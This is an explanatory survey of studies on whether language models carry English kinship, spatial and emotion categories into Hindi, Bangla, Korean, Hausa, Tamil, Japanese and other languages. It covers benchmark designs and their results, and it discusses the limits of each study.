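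But English can't explain why the model preferred the paternal word, because *grandmother* applies to both sides of the family. In Hindi, the five models together scored 43 points higher on paternal relatives than on their maternal counterparts. The difference was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 3 for GLM-5.1. In Korean, the average difference was 4 points, and the models did better with a mother's sister than with a father's sister. Paternal relatives scored 9 points higher even in Tamil, where most of the pairs share one word, so small differences mean little.

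A preference for each language's more common words would fit this pattern better than a pull toward English, though Pardasani and Singh didn't measure how common the words are. Their test also has little power to separate the two explanations. Both tendencies would merge categories, and for nearly all the relationships tested, English makes fewer distinctions than the other language, or the same ones.

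In *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested some cases where English makes more distinctions than other kin systems do. They gave six finished models made-up family trees and asked about them under the rules of seven types of kin system. In the Hawaiian type, for example, a mother's sister is also a "mother". If a model calls her an aunt, it is adding a distinction that English makes, and a shrinking vocabulary can't explain that error.

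The models averaged 94% on the two types that needed no such regrouping, including the English type, and 81% on the other five. (The paper's own averages, 96.0% and 81.8%, cover only the three open-weight models.) The researchers sorted 382 errors by GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B. In 81 of them, about a fifth, the model had applied English-type terms to another system. Incomplete reasoning was more common, with 114 errors.

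This is the most direct evidence of a pull toward English in kinship, but the whole test was in English. A model that writes "aunt" in English for a woman the Hawaiian system classes as a mother might still use the right word in Hawaiian. The questions also named the kin system, so they tested whether a model could follow another system on request, not which system it uses by default.

Unfamiliar vocabulary may account for part of the difficulty. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four models 500 pairs of matching kinship problems, one in familiar words and one in invented words with explicit definitions. The invented words lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 35.6 percentage points. Calling an aunt *mother* poses a similar problem, because the model has to follow a definition that conflicts with the word's usual meaning. More room to reason, or different instructions, could substantially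 reduce the loss.

### Bangla errors that English cannot explain

Bangla has separate words for a father's brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*). For *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 345 kinship puzzles in Bangla. Each puzzle described a chain of relationships and offered four terms as answers. The wrong answers tested whether the model had kept track of the side of the family and the generation.

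Twelve finished models scored between 32% and 92%, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, and GPT-4o scored 68%. The best models could therefore keep track of these distinctions in Bangla, at least when they could choose the answer from a list.

Some errors show a drift in other directions. Bangla has some kin terms that differ between Muslims and Hindus, a distinction English kin terms don't make. When models used a term from the wrong community, most were more likely to use a Muslim term for a Hindu family than the reverse. The researchers found a significant imbalance in eleven of the twelve models, although each model made only 24 to 65 such errors. Most people in Bangladesh are Muslim, so the models may have been following the majority.

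The models also overused *apni*, the most formal of three Bangla words for "you", especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. English has only one word for "you", so this preference can't have come directly from English. Sijan and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too much formal and translated Bangla. Raters who reward politeness could have the same effect during preference tuning, but the study didn't include base models, which would help decide between these explanations.

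### Which uncle?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate "My uncle is coming on Sunday" into Hindi. The translation is *Mere ___ ravivar ko aa rahe hain*, and only the missing word depends on which uncle is coming. Besides *tau*, *chacha* and *mama*, Hindi has *phupha* for a father's sister's husband and *mausa* for a mother's sister's husband.

| What the user has said about the uncle | Words that remain possible | What the assistant should do |
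|---|---|---|
| Nothing | tau, chacha, mama, phupha, mausa | Ask how he is related |
| He is younger than the user's father | chacha, mama, phupha, mausa | Ask how he is related |
| He is the father's brother | tau, chacha | Ask which brother is older |
| He is the father's younger brother | chacha | Translate |
| He is the mother's brother | mama | Translate without asking his age |

An assistant could easily go wrong on the second row. "Younger than my father" suggests *chacha*, but the uncle could also be the mother's younger brother. In the last row, asking about age would only annoy the user, since *mama* covers both the mother's elder and younger brothers.

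The assistant can translate the sentence and ask which uncle is meant in the same reply. It can use one of the five words, say which uncle it has assumed, and list the other four. That seems the best default in a chat, because a user who doesn't speak Hindi couldn't otherwise notice a wrong guess. If the assistant is translating a novel and can't ask, it should search the rest of the text for clues and use the same word throughout.

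A broader word is sometimes safer because, as Khishigsuren and colleagues argue, losing a little information does less harm than adding something false. A translator who doesn't know whether an English speaker's brother is older or younger can use *testvér* ("sibling") in Hungarian. But Mongolian has no word for "sibling", and "relative" may sound wrong. Hindi speakers use the loanword *uncle*, but often for men outside the family, so it could also mislead.

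Older translation programs often chose a kinship term that the sentence ruled out. In December 2021, Google Translate rendered "My brother is three years younger than me" with the word for an elder brother in Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian. The Korean word also implied that the speaker was a man. In an Arabic example from Khalilia and colleagues, "cousin" in "his cousin gave birth to a twin" was translated with the term for a father's brother's son.

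Current models passed 33% of Pardasani and Singh's prompts with general words like "uncle", but that rate is a poor measure of whether they handle the ambiguity better. A model had to ask, offer several terms or guess, and the program accepted only one term for each prompt. A model would therefore have failed if it asked "which uncle?" and passed if it guessed the expected one.

### Testing before and after post-training

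None of these studies compared a finished model with its base version. Comparing finished models with each other doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, also differ in size, training data and support for the three languages.

Llama's Korean messages are the most likely sign of a post-training effect. The model picked every Korean term correctly from options in Korean script, so it could read them. Yet its messages used the Latin alphabet and added a translation, which is a typical way to answer an English speaker who is learning Korean. Models mostly learn how to format answers in post-training. But such an effect would change how the model presents its answers without changing how it groups relatives.

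Base models don't reliably follow requests, so researchers could have native speakers write short Hindi passages that make the relationship clear and stop just before the kin term. They could then compare the probabilities that the base and tuned models give to *tau*, *chacha* and *mama*. If the base model favored *tau* for a father's elder brother and the tuned model favored *chacha*, post-training would have weakened the distinction.

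The test should also include words that are broader than their English equivalents, such as Korean *tongsaeng*, a younger sibling of either sex. If post-training pulled the model's Korean toward English categories, the tuned model should specify the sibling's sex more often than the base model does, and more often than Korean speakers do.

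## Whose way of describing space do models use?

In tests, vision-language models from 2024, which answer questions about images, mostly described where objects were the way English speakers do. GPT-4o did so even in Hausa and Tamil. The tests covered only finished models, so we can't tell whether this pattern came from pretraining or post-training.

Spatial words are harder to compare than kin terms because the meaning of a phrase like "left of the car" can depend on where the viewer stands and which way the car points. Languages differ in what they measure direction from. They also differ in how they group kinds of contact, such as whether they use the same word for a cup on a table and a ring on a finger.

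### Three frames of reference

Suppose you are facing north and looking at a parked car. Its front points to your left, and a ball is on the far side. A frame of reference is the coordinate system a speaker uses to say where the ball is. The table shows the three main types, with linguists' names in brackets.

| Frame of reference | Where the ball is | If you look from the far side instead | If the car turns around |
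|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-centered (relative) | Behind the car | In front of the car | Behind the car |
| Object-centered (intrinsic) | On the car's right | On the car's right | On the car's left |
| Absolute | North of the car | North of the car | North of the car |

English speakers use viewer-centered and object-centered descriptions for nearby objects and keep compass directions for larger distances. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, had American students describe photographs of a toy girl and an umbrella to a partner. Of the descriptions, 82% were viewer-centered, 18% were object-centered and none were absolute.

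Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only absolute terms, even for the body. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) reports that they would warn you of an ant on your "south leg". Speakers of Tzeltal, in Mexico, use the slope of their land, which falls toward the north. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* gives the example of a machete standing "downhillwards of the doorway". Majid and colleagues list 20 languages, and only speakers of Dutch, English and Japanese prefer the viewer-centered frame alone. A model that used this frame would therefore be following speakers' usage in Japanese but replacing it in Tzeltal.

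### Which side of a tree is its front?

Viewer-centered systems also differ from one another. A tree has no front of its own, so speakers have to give it one. *Turn around to have a look?* (Beller, Singmann and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three ways to do this: reflection, translation and rotation. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives English, Hausa and Tamil as examples.

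| Where the ball is | English (reflection) | Hausa (translation) | Tamil (rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between you and the tree | In front of the tree | Behind the tree | In front of the tree |
| Beyond the tree | Behind the tree | In front of the tree | Behind the tree |
| Beside the tree, on your left | Left of the tree | Left of the tree | Right of the tree |

Hausa speakers describe a tree as if it faced the same way they do. Tamil speakers describe it as if it faced them, as another person would, so its left is on their right. English speakers also treat the tree as facing them, but they use their own left and right.

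Speakers don't always follow these preferences. Hausa also allows the English reading of "in front of", although Lee and colleagues note that it is less common and can confuse listeners. Majid and colleagues list all three frames of reference as preferred in Tamil. One English-like answer in either language is therefore weak evidence that a model is English-centric. It would be better to compare how often the model and native speakers give such answers.

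### Do people remember scenes the way they describe them?

The linguist Stephen Levinson and colleagues tested whether these differences extend beyond speech. A participant studied three toy animals in a row on a table, all facing north, which was to the participant's right. The participant then turned around to a second table and set the animals up the same way. Someone who remembered the animals as facing right would now point them south, while someone who remembered them as facing north would point them north again, which was now to the left.

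Dutch speakers overwhelmingly kept the animals facing right, and Tzeltal speakers kept them facing north. A similar task with cards gave the same result. Majid and colleagues classify more than 80% of the Tzeltal speakers as absolute thinkers, using a standard of six matching answers in eight trials. Across ten communities, including seven where absolute terms are the usual way to describe space, people's solutions matched the frame most used in their language.

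Li and Gleitman objected that the surroundings differed too. The Tzeltal speakers worked outdoors on their hill, near a large house, while the Dutch speakers worked in a laboratory. Li and Gleitman therefore repeated the animal task with American students, keeping the language the same and changing the surroundings.

- With the blinds down in a plain room, the students mostly chose the viewer-centered solution, as the Dutch speakers had.
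- With the blinds up or outdoors, where they could see buildings, about half chose the absolute solution. The difference from the plain room was statistically significant for the outdoor group but narrowly missed significance for the ten students with the blinds up.
- In a further experiment, a toy pair of ducks stood at one end of each table. When the ducks stayed on the south side, students answered like the Tzeltal speakers. When the ducks stayed on the student's right, they answered like the Dutch speakers.

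The ducks may have made it nearly obvious to students which solution to choose. But the blinds and the outdoor setting were subtler cues, and they still changed the answers. The instruction was also ambiguous. When students could see landmarks, 70% asked what "the same" meant, compared with 20% when the blinds were down.

Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) replied in *Returning the tables* that the most plausible explanation was still that different languages lead people to encode space differently. According to Majid and colleagues, the link between language and memory remained when researchers controlled the surroundings. They also note that rural speakers of Yukatek in Mexico gave viewer-centered solutions, so living in the countryside cannot be the whole explanation.

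In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two other researchers found that Tzeltal-speaking adults could easily reason with their own left and right, sometimes more easily than with absolute directions. Bohnemeyer and Levinson answered that practice in a language is bound to influence thinking, as other kinds of expertise do. Both could be true if a language shapes which frame of reference people normally use without preventing them from using others. A test of which frame a model uses by default is likewise weak evidence of whether it can switch to another.

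### Tight fit and loose fit

English uses *in* when one thing contains another and *on* when one supports another. Korean speakers often pay attention to how tightly things fit. The verb *kkita* covers both putting a ring on a finger and putting a book in a tight slipcase, although English uses *on* for the ring and *in* for the book. Putting an apple in a bowl takes a different verb, because the fit is loose. Each language makes a distinction that the other doesn't, so neither system is simply a finer version of the other.

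Majid and colleagues cite a study in which nine-month-olds from different language backgrounds distinguished tight from loose containment, as Korean does, while adults' sensitivity to the distinction depended on whether their language used it.

Linguists usually study spatial words with a set of 71 drawings, including a cup on a table and a ring on a finger. Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to label the drawings in 23 languages. In six of the seven languages with data from at least 13 speakers, more than 90% of the model's labels matched at least one speaker's.

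Korean was the exception. For 15 drawings, Gemini answered with only the particle *-e*, which marks location in general. No speaker used it alone, and many gave verbs meaning "fitted on" for the ring or "hanging" for a telephone on a wall. In Spanish, Gemini chose *en*, which can mean "in", "on" or "at", for 41 of the 71 drawings. Speakers were often more specific, using *sobre* ("on") for the cup or *adentro* ("inside") for a fish in a bowl.

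These answers lost distinctions without following English. *En* and *-e* each cover both *in* and *on*, so a model drifting toward English should have separated those meanings more often. A preference for common, general words fits the answers better. The request for "a single spatial term" may also have encouraged Gemini to give a particle where a Korean speaker would choose a verb.

The prompt included an English speaker's label for every drawing and an instruction not to translate it. The labels could have pulled answers toward English, which makes the general Korean and Spanish terms more striking. Removing the drawings and leaving only the objects' names hardly changed the scores, so Gemini apparently relied on what it had learned about how people describe cups and tables.

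### Nine models and a ball

The main evidence of English-centric spatial language comes from COMFORT, a test that Lee and colleagues built from computer-generated images. In one set, one ball moves through 36 evenly spaced positions around another. In the second set, a basketball moves around one of ten things with a clear front, such as a car, a dog or a sofa. A woman in the picture faces right, so "left of the car" could mean left from the camera's viewpoint, the car's or hers.

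The models answered yes or no to questions such as "Is the basketball behind the car?" The English version had 720 questions about pairs of balls and 57,600 about the other objects. Only some of the questions named a viewpoint.

The researchers calculated how strongly each model favored "yes" over "no" and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, because models tend to say "yes" too often. They then compared the results with an ideal curve:

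λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the ball's actual direction and the direction in the question. For "behind", the ideal value is 1 if the ball is directly behind the car, 0.5 if it is at the side and 0 if it is in front. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the ideal value, multiplied by 100. Calculating the error separately for each convention shows which one a model follows most closely.

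An error can be low without being close to 0. A model that answered with complete confidence and was always on the correct side would still have an error of about 24, because the ideal curve changes gradually.

Six of the nine models followed the English convention for balls. For example, GPT-4o's error was 27 under the English convention, 50 under the Hausa one and 56 under the Tamil one. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, the same six preferred the camera's for cars and other objects. The other three, from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference, partly because they often misreported which objects were in the picture.

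Naming another viewpoint hardly helped. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time from the camera's viewpoint, but only about 53% from the object's and 49% from the woman's, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The models may have been bad at working out what lies to the left of something that faces another way. English speakers can also describe a scene from the car's or another person's viewpoint, so this result isn't good evidence that the models are English-centric.

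### GPT-4o in 109 languages

Lee and colleagues tested only GPT-4o in other languages, because the open models were weaker or less multilingual. They translated the questions with Google's software and didn't specify whose viewpoint to use. To save computing time, they kept only the four positions directly in front, behind, left and right. With so few positions, even a fully confident and correct model would have an error of about 35.

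| Convention | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-centered, as in English | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Viewer-centered, as in Tamil | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Viewer-centered, as in Hausa | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Object-centered | 50.9 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three languages. It preferred a viewer-centered frame in nearly all of the 109 languages tested. In the few exceptions, such as Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, its answers were close to guesses.

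Nobody asked speakers of Tamil or Hausa about these pictures, so the comparison relies on earlier descriptions of their languages. It also used cars, dogs and sofas, which have their own fronts, while the differences between the English, Hausa and Tamil conventions matter most for objects without fronts, such as balls and trees. A Hausa speaker might well use a car's own front to describe where a basketball is.

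The translated questions are another weakness. The researchers checked them by translating them back into English, and dropped 23 languages in which the translations failed or GPT-4o didn't give usable yes-or-no answers. But an awkward sentence can pass this check and still lead a model to respond as it would in English. COMFORT also left out absolute directions, so it couldn't test whether models replace them with *left* and *right*.

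All nine models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The result in Hausa and Tamil is still the most direct evidence that a model applied an English spatial convention to other languages.

### Later tests

Object-centered questions remain difficult. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) reports that both COMFORT and *FoREST* (2025), another benchmark, showed large drops in performance when models had to use an object's own viewpoint. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that when researchers hid the images from Qwen 2.5-VL 7B, its performance fell by 14.8% on viewer-centered tasks but rose by 1.1% on tasks that required another viewpoint. The model had probably made little use of the images on the second kind of task.

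Words like *this* and *that* also divide space differently across languages. Japanese has *kono* for things near the speaker, *sono* for things near the listener or at a middle distance, and *ano* for things far from both. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) showed four Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL models a disk at three distances and compared the models' word choices with those of native speakers (*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*).

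People used the word for distant things more as the disk moved away, but the models almost never gave it a probability above 5% in Japanese or Korean, except for the largest Qwen model in Japanese. This pattern doesn't look like English, which also has a word for distant things. When Gemini translated the English prompt literally, it kept the near and far words and left out the middle one, which the researchers had to add. The models' results are based on few images. The smallest Gemma model identified the colored shape correctly in only 12 of the 60 Japanese trials, and the researchers discarded the rest. All four models were instruction-tuned.

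### What further training can change

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that post-training can change a model's frame of reference, in *AlloEgo-VLM*. They asked five models where things were without specifying a viewpoint. In 95% to 100% of their answers, the models didn't specify one either, so phrases like "right of the sofa" were ambiguous.

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on about 4,000 examples that described each scene from both the observer's and the object's viewpoint. GPT-4o graded the descriptions from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5-VL 7B, the score for the observer's viewpoint rose from 4.5 to 8.2, and the score for the object's viewpoint from 2.7 to 6.3. Detailed instructions without training raised the scores only to 5.4 and 4.2.

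They also tested Qwen in a simulated robot that had to find things from requests such as "the plant right of the sofa". The researchers counted the sofa's own right as correct. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 57% to 78%. When the sofa faced the robot, successes rose from 0 to 10 out of 10, but with a wheelchair seen from behind, they fell from 10 to 5.

English speakers usually mean their own right-hand side in such a request, so the training moved the robot away from the usual English reading. A few thousand examples were enough to make a model follow the convention the examples' writers chose. The same method could presumably teach or overwrite a Hausa or Tamil convention. But Chen and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-tuned and didn't compare languages.

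Other training data mostly favors the viewer's perspective. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the viewer-centered frame is the most common in the spatial datasets it surveys. Lee and colleagues suspect that web photographs also favor this frame, because people naturally describe a picture as they see it on the screen. They also note that developers of multilingual models rely heavily on machine-translated captions, which could carry English conventions into Hausa before or during post-training.

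None of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version on spatial language. Images make the comparison difficult, because some models, including LLaVA, learn to answer questions about pictures through instruction tuning. A written test like the one suggested for kin terms would avoid this problem. A Hausa passage could describe a goat standing between a man and the tree he is looking at, and stop just before the word that places the goat "behind" or "in front of" the tree. If post-training changed the model's preference from "behind" to "in front of", that would be a shift toward English.

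Absolute directions need a separate test, since Chen and colleagues excluded them too. Nobody has checked whether raters teach models to avoid phrases such as "the cup north of the plate". Guugu Yimithirr probably has too little written text for a model to learn its system well. Balinese, whose speakers also prefer absolute terms, would be a more practical language to test.

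## Do models carry English emotion concepts into other languages?

Post-trained assistants often misjudge how people in other countries would feel, and asking in the local language doesn't reliably help. There is much less evidence that their mistakes follow the meanings of English emotion words. Most studies comparing emotion concepts before and after post-training used English, and they mostly found small changes.

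### One word for two feelings

German *Sehnsucht*, a strong longing for a different life, has no direct English translation. More often, a word has a translation, but the two words cover different ranges of meaning. Persian *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while *dard*, in a dialect of the Caucasian language Dargwa, means both grief and anxiety. Linguists call the use of one word for two concepts colexification. It is useful evidence because languages tend to colexify concepts that people see as similar, such as "water" and "sea".

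Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared emotion vocabularies in 2,474 languages by studying colexification, where one word names more than one concept. They counted how many languages colexified each pair of 24 emotion concepts, then built a network for each of 20 language families and looked for clusters of concepts that often share words. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese.

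The clusters of emotion concepts differed widely between language families. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.09, close to the 0 expected by chance. Many concepts in sparse networks have no links, which can artificially lower this score. When the researchers kept only comparisons with more agreement than chance, the average rose to 0.22. Color concepts scored 0.35 and 0.41 on the same two measures. A model that applied English categories everywhere would therefore probably make worse mistakes with emotions than with colors.

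Language families that were geographically closer had somewhat more similar clusters, as one would expect if languages inherit or borrow their emotion concepts. But valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and activation, or arousal (how much it stirs up the body), mattered almost everywhere. Valence best predicted the clusters in 13 of the 19 families in this analysis, and activation did in the other six. Exceptions included Austronesian languages that use one word for both pity and love.

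A model could therefore know that grief is unpleasant in every language and still use *ænduh* as if it meant only "grief".

### Are English emotion words neutral?

The 24 concepts have English labels, such as "anger" and "anxiety". In *Emotions across Languages and Cultures* (1999), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka objected to treating such words as neutral, arguing that "anger" and "sadness" are English categories with no better claim to be universal than those of any other language. A psychologist who asks whether every culture has anger has already assumed the English boundaries of the feeling.

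Wierzbicka proposed describing emotions with a small set of simple meanings, such as "good", "bad", "want" and "do", which she says every language can express. In these terms, an angry person thinks roughly "this person did something bad" and "I want to do something to this person because of it". A researcher can then check whether the nearest word to "angry" in another language involves the same thoughts.

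Universalists reply that people can feel the same emotions even if their languages have different words for them. Tahitian has no direct word for sadness, but Tahitians may still feel sad. On this view, evolution gave all humans a few basic emotions, and many languages have words for anger and sadness because their speakers share those experiences. In an early study that Jackson and colleagues cite, people in remote Papua New Guinea matched posed faces to emotional situations about as well as North Americans did. But the participants had to choose from a fixed set of answers, and studies with fewer constraints have found more variation.

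Both sides could be partly right, since people might share many feelings but group them differently. Researchers don't have to settle the dispute to test a language model, because a model can misuse a Persian emotion word whether or not Persian and English speakers feel the same emotions. But Wierzbicka's warning applies to the tests too. If every answer has to be a translated English label such as "anger" or "guilt", the test can't show whether a model can use the other language's own categories.

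### Three ways to get an emotion wrong

A model might choose the wrong word, expect an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or talk about feelings in an English style. These failures can occur separately, and each needs a different test.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong emotion word | A model uses Persian *ænduh* for grief but never for regret | Ask speakers which word they would use in many situations |
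| Wrong norm | A model expects a Japanese employee to show pride on receiving an award in front of coworkers | Ask people in Japan what they would feel or show |
| English style | A model answers a Japanese user's bad news with a literal version of "your feelings are valid" | Compare its reply with what Japanese speakers write |

Only the first failure directly concerns conceptual categories. Most studies of emotion in language models have tested the second.

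### The early finding

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, looked for English influence in the embeddings of XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in many languages. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and sentences. They are not directly comparable across models, so the researchers compared the distances between emotions within each model. In their illustration, joy's distances from four other emotions are 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 in one model, and 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25 in another. The correlation between these two lists is about 0.83, so both models place joy in a similar position relative to the other four.

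They repeated this for 271 emotions, using XLM-RoBERTa and separate models for each language. The table shows the average correlations.

| Language | Its own model compared with XLM-RoBERTa | Compared with English, in separate models | Compared with English, within XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

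The last two columns show that languages resemble English more when they share a model, but this could also happen if all the languages moved toward one another. The first column is better evidence of a pull toward English, because English emotions kept nearly the same arrangement in the shared model while those of the other languages changed considerably.

But the separate models were trained on different text, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers also used a machine-translated list of 271 English emotions, which produced only 210 different Chinese entries. This list left out any distinction that Chinese makes but English doesn't.

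XLM-RoBERTa was trained only to fill in missing words, so preference tuning can't have caused this result. Havaldar and colleagues also tested a version trained further to give translations the same embedding as the English sentence. Its embeddings correlated with the original's at 0.48 for English, but only 0.10 for Chinese and 0.28 for Spanish. Later training can therefore change embeddings more in other languages than in English, although developers don't normally train assistants this way.

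Psychologists have reported that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, while shame is more acceptable in Japan. The researchers also looked for this difference in XLM-RoBERTa. As they expected, the model represented English pride as slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame as slightly less pleasant than Japanese shame. But it didn't represent English pride as more intense, and they called the result inconclusive.

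They also gave GPT-3 six situations, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, and measured how likely it was to continue with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed" in each language. These probabilities depended more on the situation than on the language. They used *davinci*, the version of GPT-3 before instruction tuning. The comparison between languages is rough because a phrase's total probability depends on how many tokens the model splits it into, which differs between English and Japanese.

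The paper's claim that ChatGPT reflects Western norms is based on a different test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 19 questions about how they would feel in situations such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated how likely a native speaker would be to give each answer. The English answers scored best. For Chinese and Japanese, the models scored higher when the question was in English and began with "You live in China" or "You live in Japan" than when it was in Chinese or Japanese.

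The best-known example may partly be a translation problem. When researchers asked GPT-4 in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, it said this would be fun and exciting. The question used *taiketsu*, which can mean a contest, so GPT-4 may have pictured a game. More generally, a low rating from Japanese speakers shows that an answer was unlike what they would say, but not that it was American.

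*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) later reported more favorable results. The study used features inside language models to predict people's valence and arousal ratings of words, and found both universal and language-specific patterns. Valence and arousal matter in nearly all languages, so predicting these ratings well is weak evidence that models represent each language's boundaries between emotions.

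### Does it help to use the local language or name the country?

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *CULEMO*. They wrote 400 questions of the form "How would you feel when…?" and translated them into Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Spanish. For each question, at least five people each from Ethiopia, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, India, Mexico and the United States chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The most common choice in each country was treated as the right answer for that country. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 29% to 55%.

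The table shows average accuracy for the five countries other than the United States, calculated from the paper's results. In the columns marked "country named", the prompt began with a sentence such as "You live in Mexico".

| Model | English, country named | English, no country | Local language, country named | Local language, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53% | 50% | 46% | 45% |
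| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | 51% | 46% | 48% |
| Ministral 8B | 53% | 53% | 30% | 30% |

Naming the country raised some models' scores by a few points and slightly lowered Gemma's. The paper's text reports much larger gains, including 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables show that score falling from 41% to 40%. Using the local language helped Gemini slightly and hurt Ministral badly. Much of the loss came in languages a model handled poorly. For example, GPT-4 scored 54% on Ethiopian answers when asked in English but 29% when asked in Amharic.

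GPT-4 sometimes gave the same answer for every country. When asked about parents arranging a marriage without the person's input, it predicted anger in all six countries. Anger was the majority answer among human respondents in only two of them, the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because "neutral" was the right answer for 87% of the German questions and 58% of the Emirati ones. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored higher than every model on the German questions and higher than GPT-4 on the Emirati ones. The models apparently predicted emotions where many people reported none. The wording may have encouraged this, since "How would you feel?" seems to imply that the person would feel something. The labels also grouped shame with guilt, so the test couldn't show whether a model distinguishes them.

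Later studies also found that prompting in the local language doesn't always improve a model's answers. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on situations whose emotional meaning differs among seven languages. On Japanese questions with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30% when prompted in Japanese, 44% in English and 39% in Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the text questions, at 47% with 14 emotions to choose from. These scores probably understate how well models do in ordinary cases, because the researchers picked situations for which three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, had predicted different emotions in different languages.

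*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) examined social norms rather than emotion and found that prompting models in the local language modestly reduced their errors. Every model still predicted less variation between societies than surveys had measured. In two of the four models, the extra variation from local-language prompts did not match real differences any better.

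Models probably do better in English because their training data contains more English text about other countries, or because they follow English instructions better. These are differences in knowledge and skill, so the advantage doesn't by itself show that the models use English emotion categories.

### The writer's country and the reader's country

All these tests are about how someone in a given country would react, but emotional messages also have an author. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) varied the country of both the author and the person reacting. They used 5,250 short descriptions of real events from an international survey of students in the 1990s, with 350 from each of 15 countries. Each description was labeled with one of seven emotions: joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek,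 named the emotion while playing a person from each of the 15 countries.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the role the model was playing. Its average accuracy ranged from 62% on Chinese events to 80% on Austrian and Malawian ones, but only from 72% to 75% across the 15 roles. Playing a Chinese person raised its accuracy on Chinese events to 67%. But matching the role to the writer gave 74% when averaged across countries, the same as the overall average.

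The scoring partly explains why the roles made so little difference. The right answer was always the writer's emotion, so a model would lose marks for correctly predicting that an Indian reader would see a Swedish event differently from the writer. The descriptions and prompts were all in English, so the study can't show which emotion words the models would use in Chinese. Differences in translation or in how much detail students gave may also have made some countries' events harder to judge.

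The models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and some labeled too many events as sadness. English has separate words for all of these emotions, so a pull toward English vocabulary can't explain the confusion.

### An English style, or an assistant's style?

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six finished models with 598 people from an earlier study of European Americans and Latin Americans. The people rated how strongly they would express different emotions in everyday situations. Compared with European Americans, Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that draw people together, such as friendly feelings and guilt, and lower ratings to emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

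When the models played European Americans, all six reversed this pattern and more strongly expressed the emotions that draw people together, especially the pleasant ones. One of the paper's tables swaps the labels for anger and guilt, so the results for pleasant emotions are more reliable. All six models also matched Mexican and Chilean answers less well when prompted in Spanish than in English.

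These models were therefore friendlier than the Americans they were supposed to imitate. If an assistant sounds too warm in Spanish, the cause may be a general assistant style rather than American norms. Researchers would have to compare the assistant's English answers with Americans' answers before calling that style English-centric.

Models' emotional style also varies by language. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models describing an ideal state used an average of 1.50 words for excited, pleasant feelings in English and 0.44 in Chinese. That fits psychologists' finding that Western cultures value excitement more, while East Asian cultures value calm. But the models also rated calm feelings as more ideal in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what psychologists would expect from that finding.

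Dai and colleagues found that models generally chose high-arousal emotions too often. GPT-4o leaned toward pleasant ones, such as amusement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward unpleasant ones, such as anger. On Japanese text questions, the models tended to choose sadness and embarrassment about 20 percentage points less often than they should have. Training for cheerfulness could contribute to GPT-4o's pattern but doesn't readily explain Claude's.

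### Could training for warmth be the cause?

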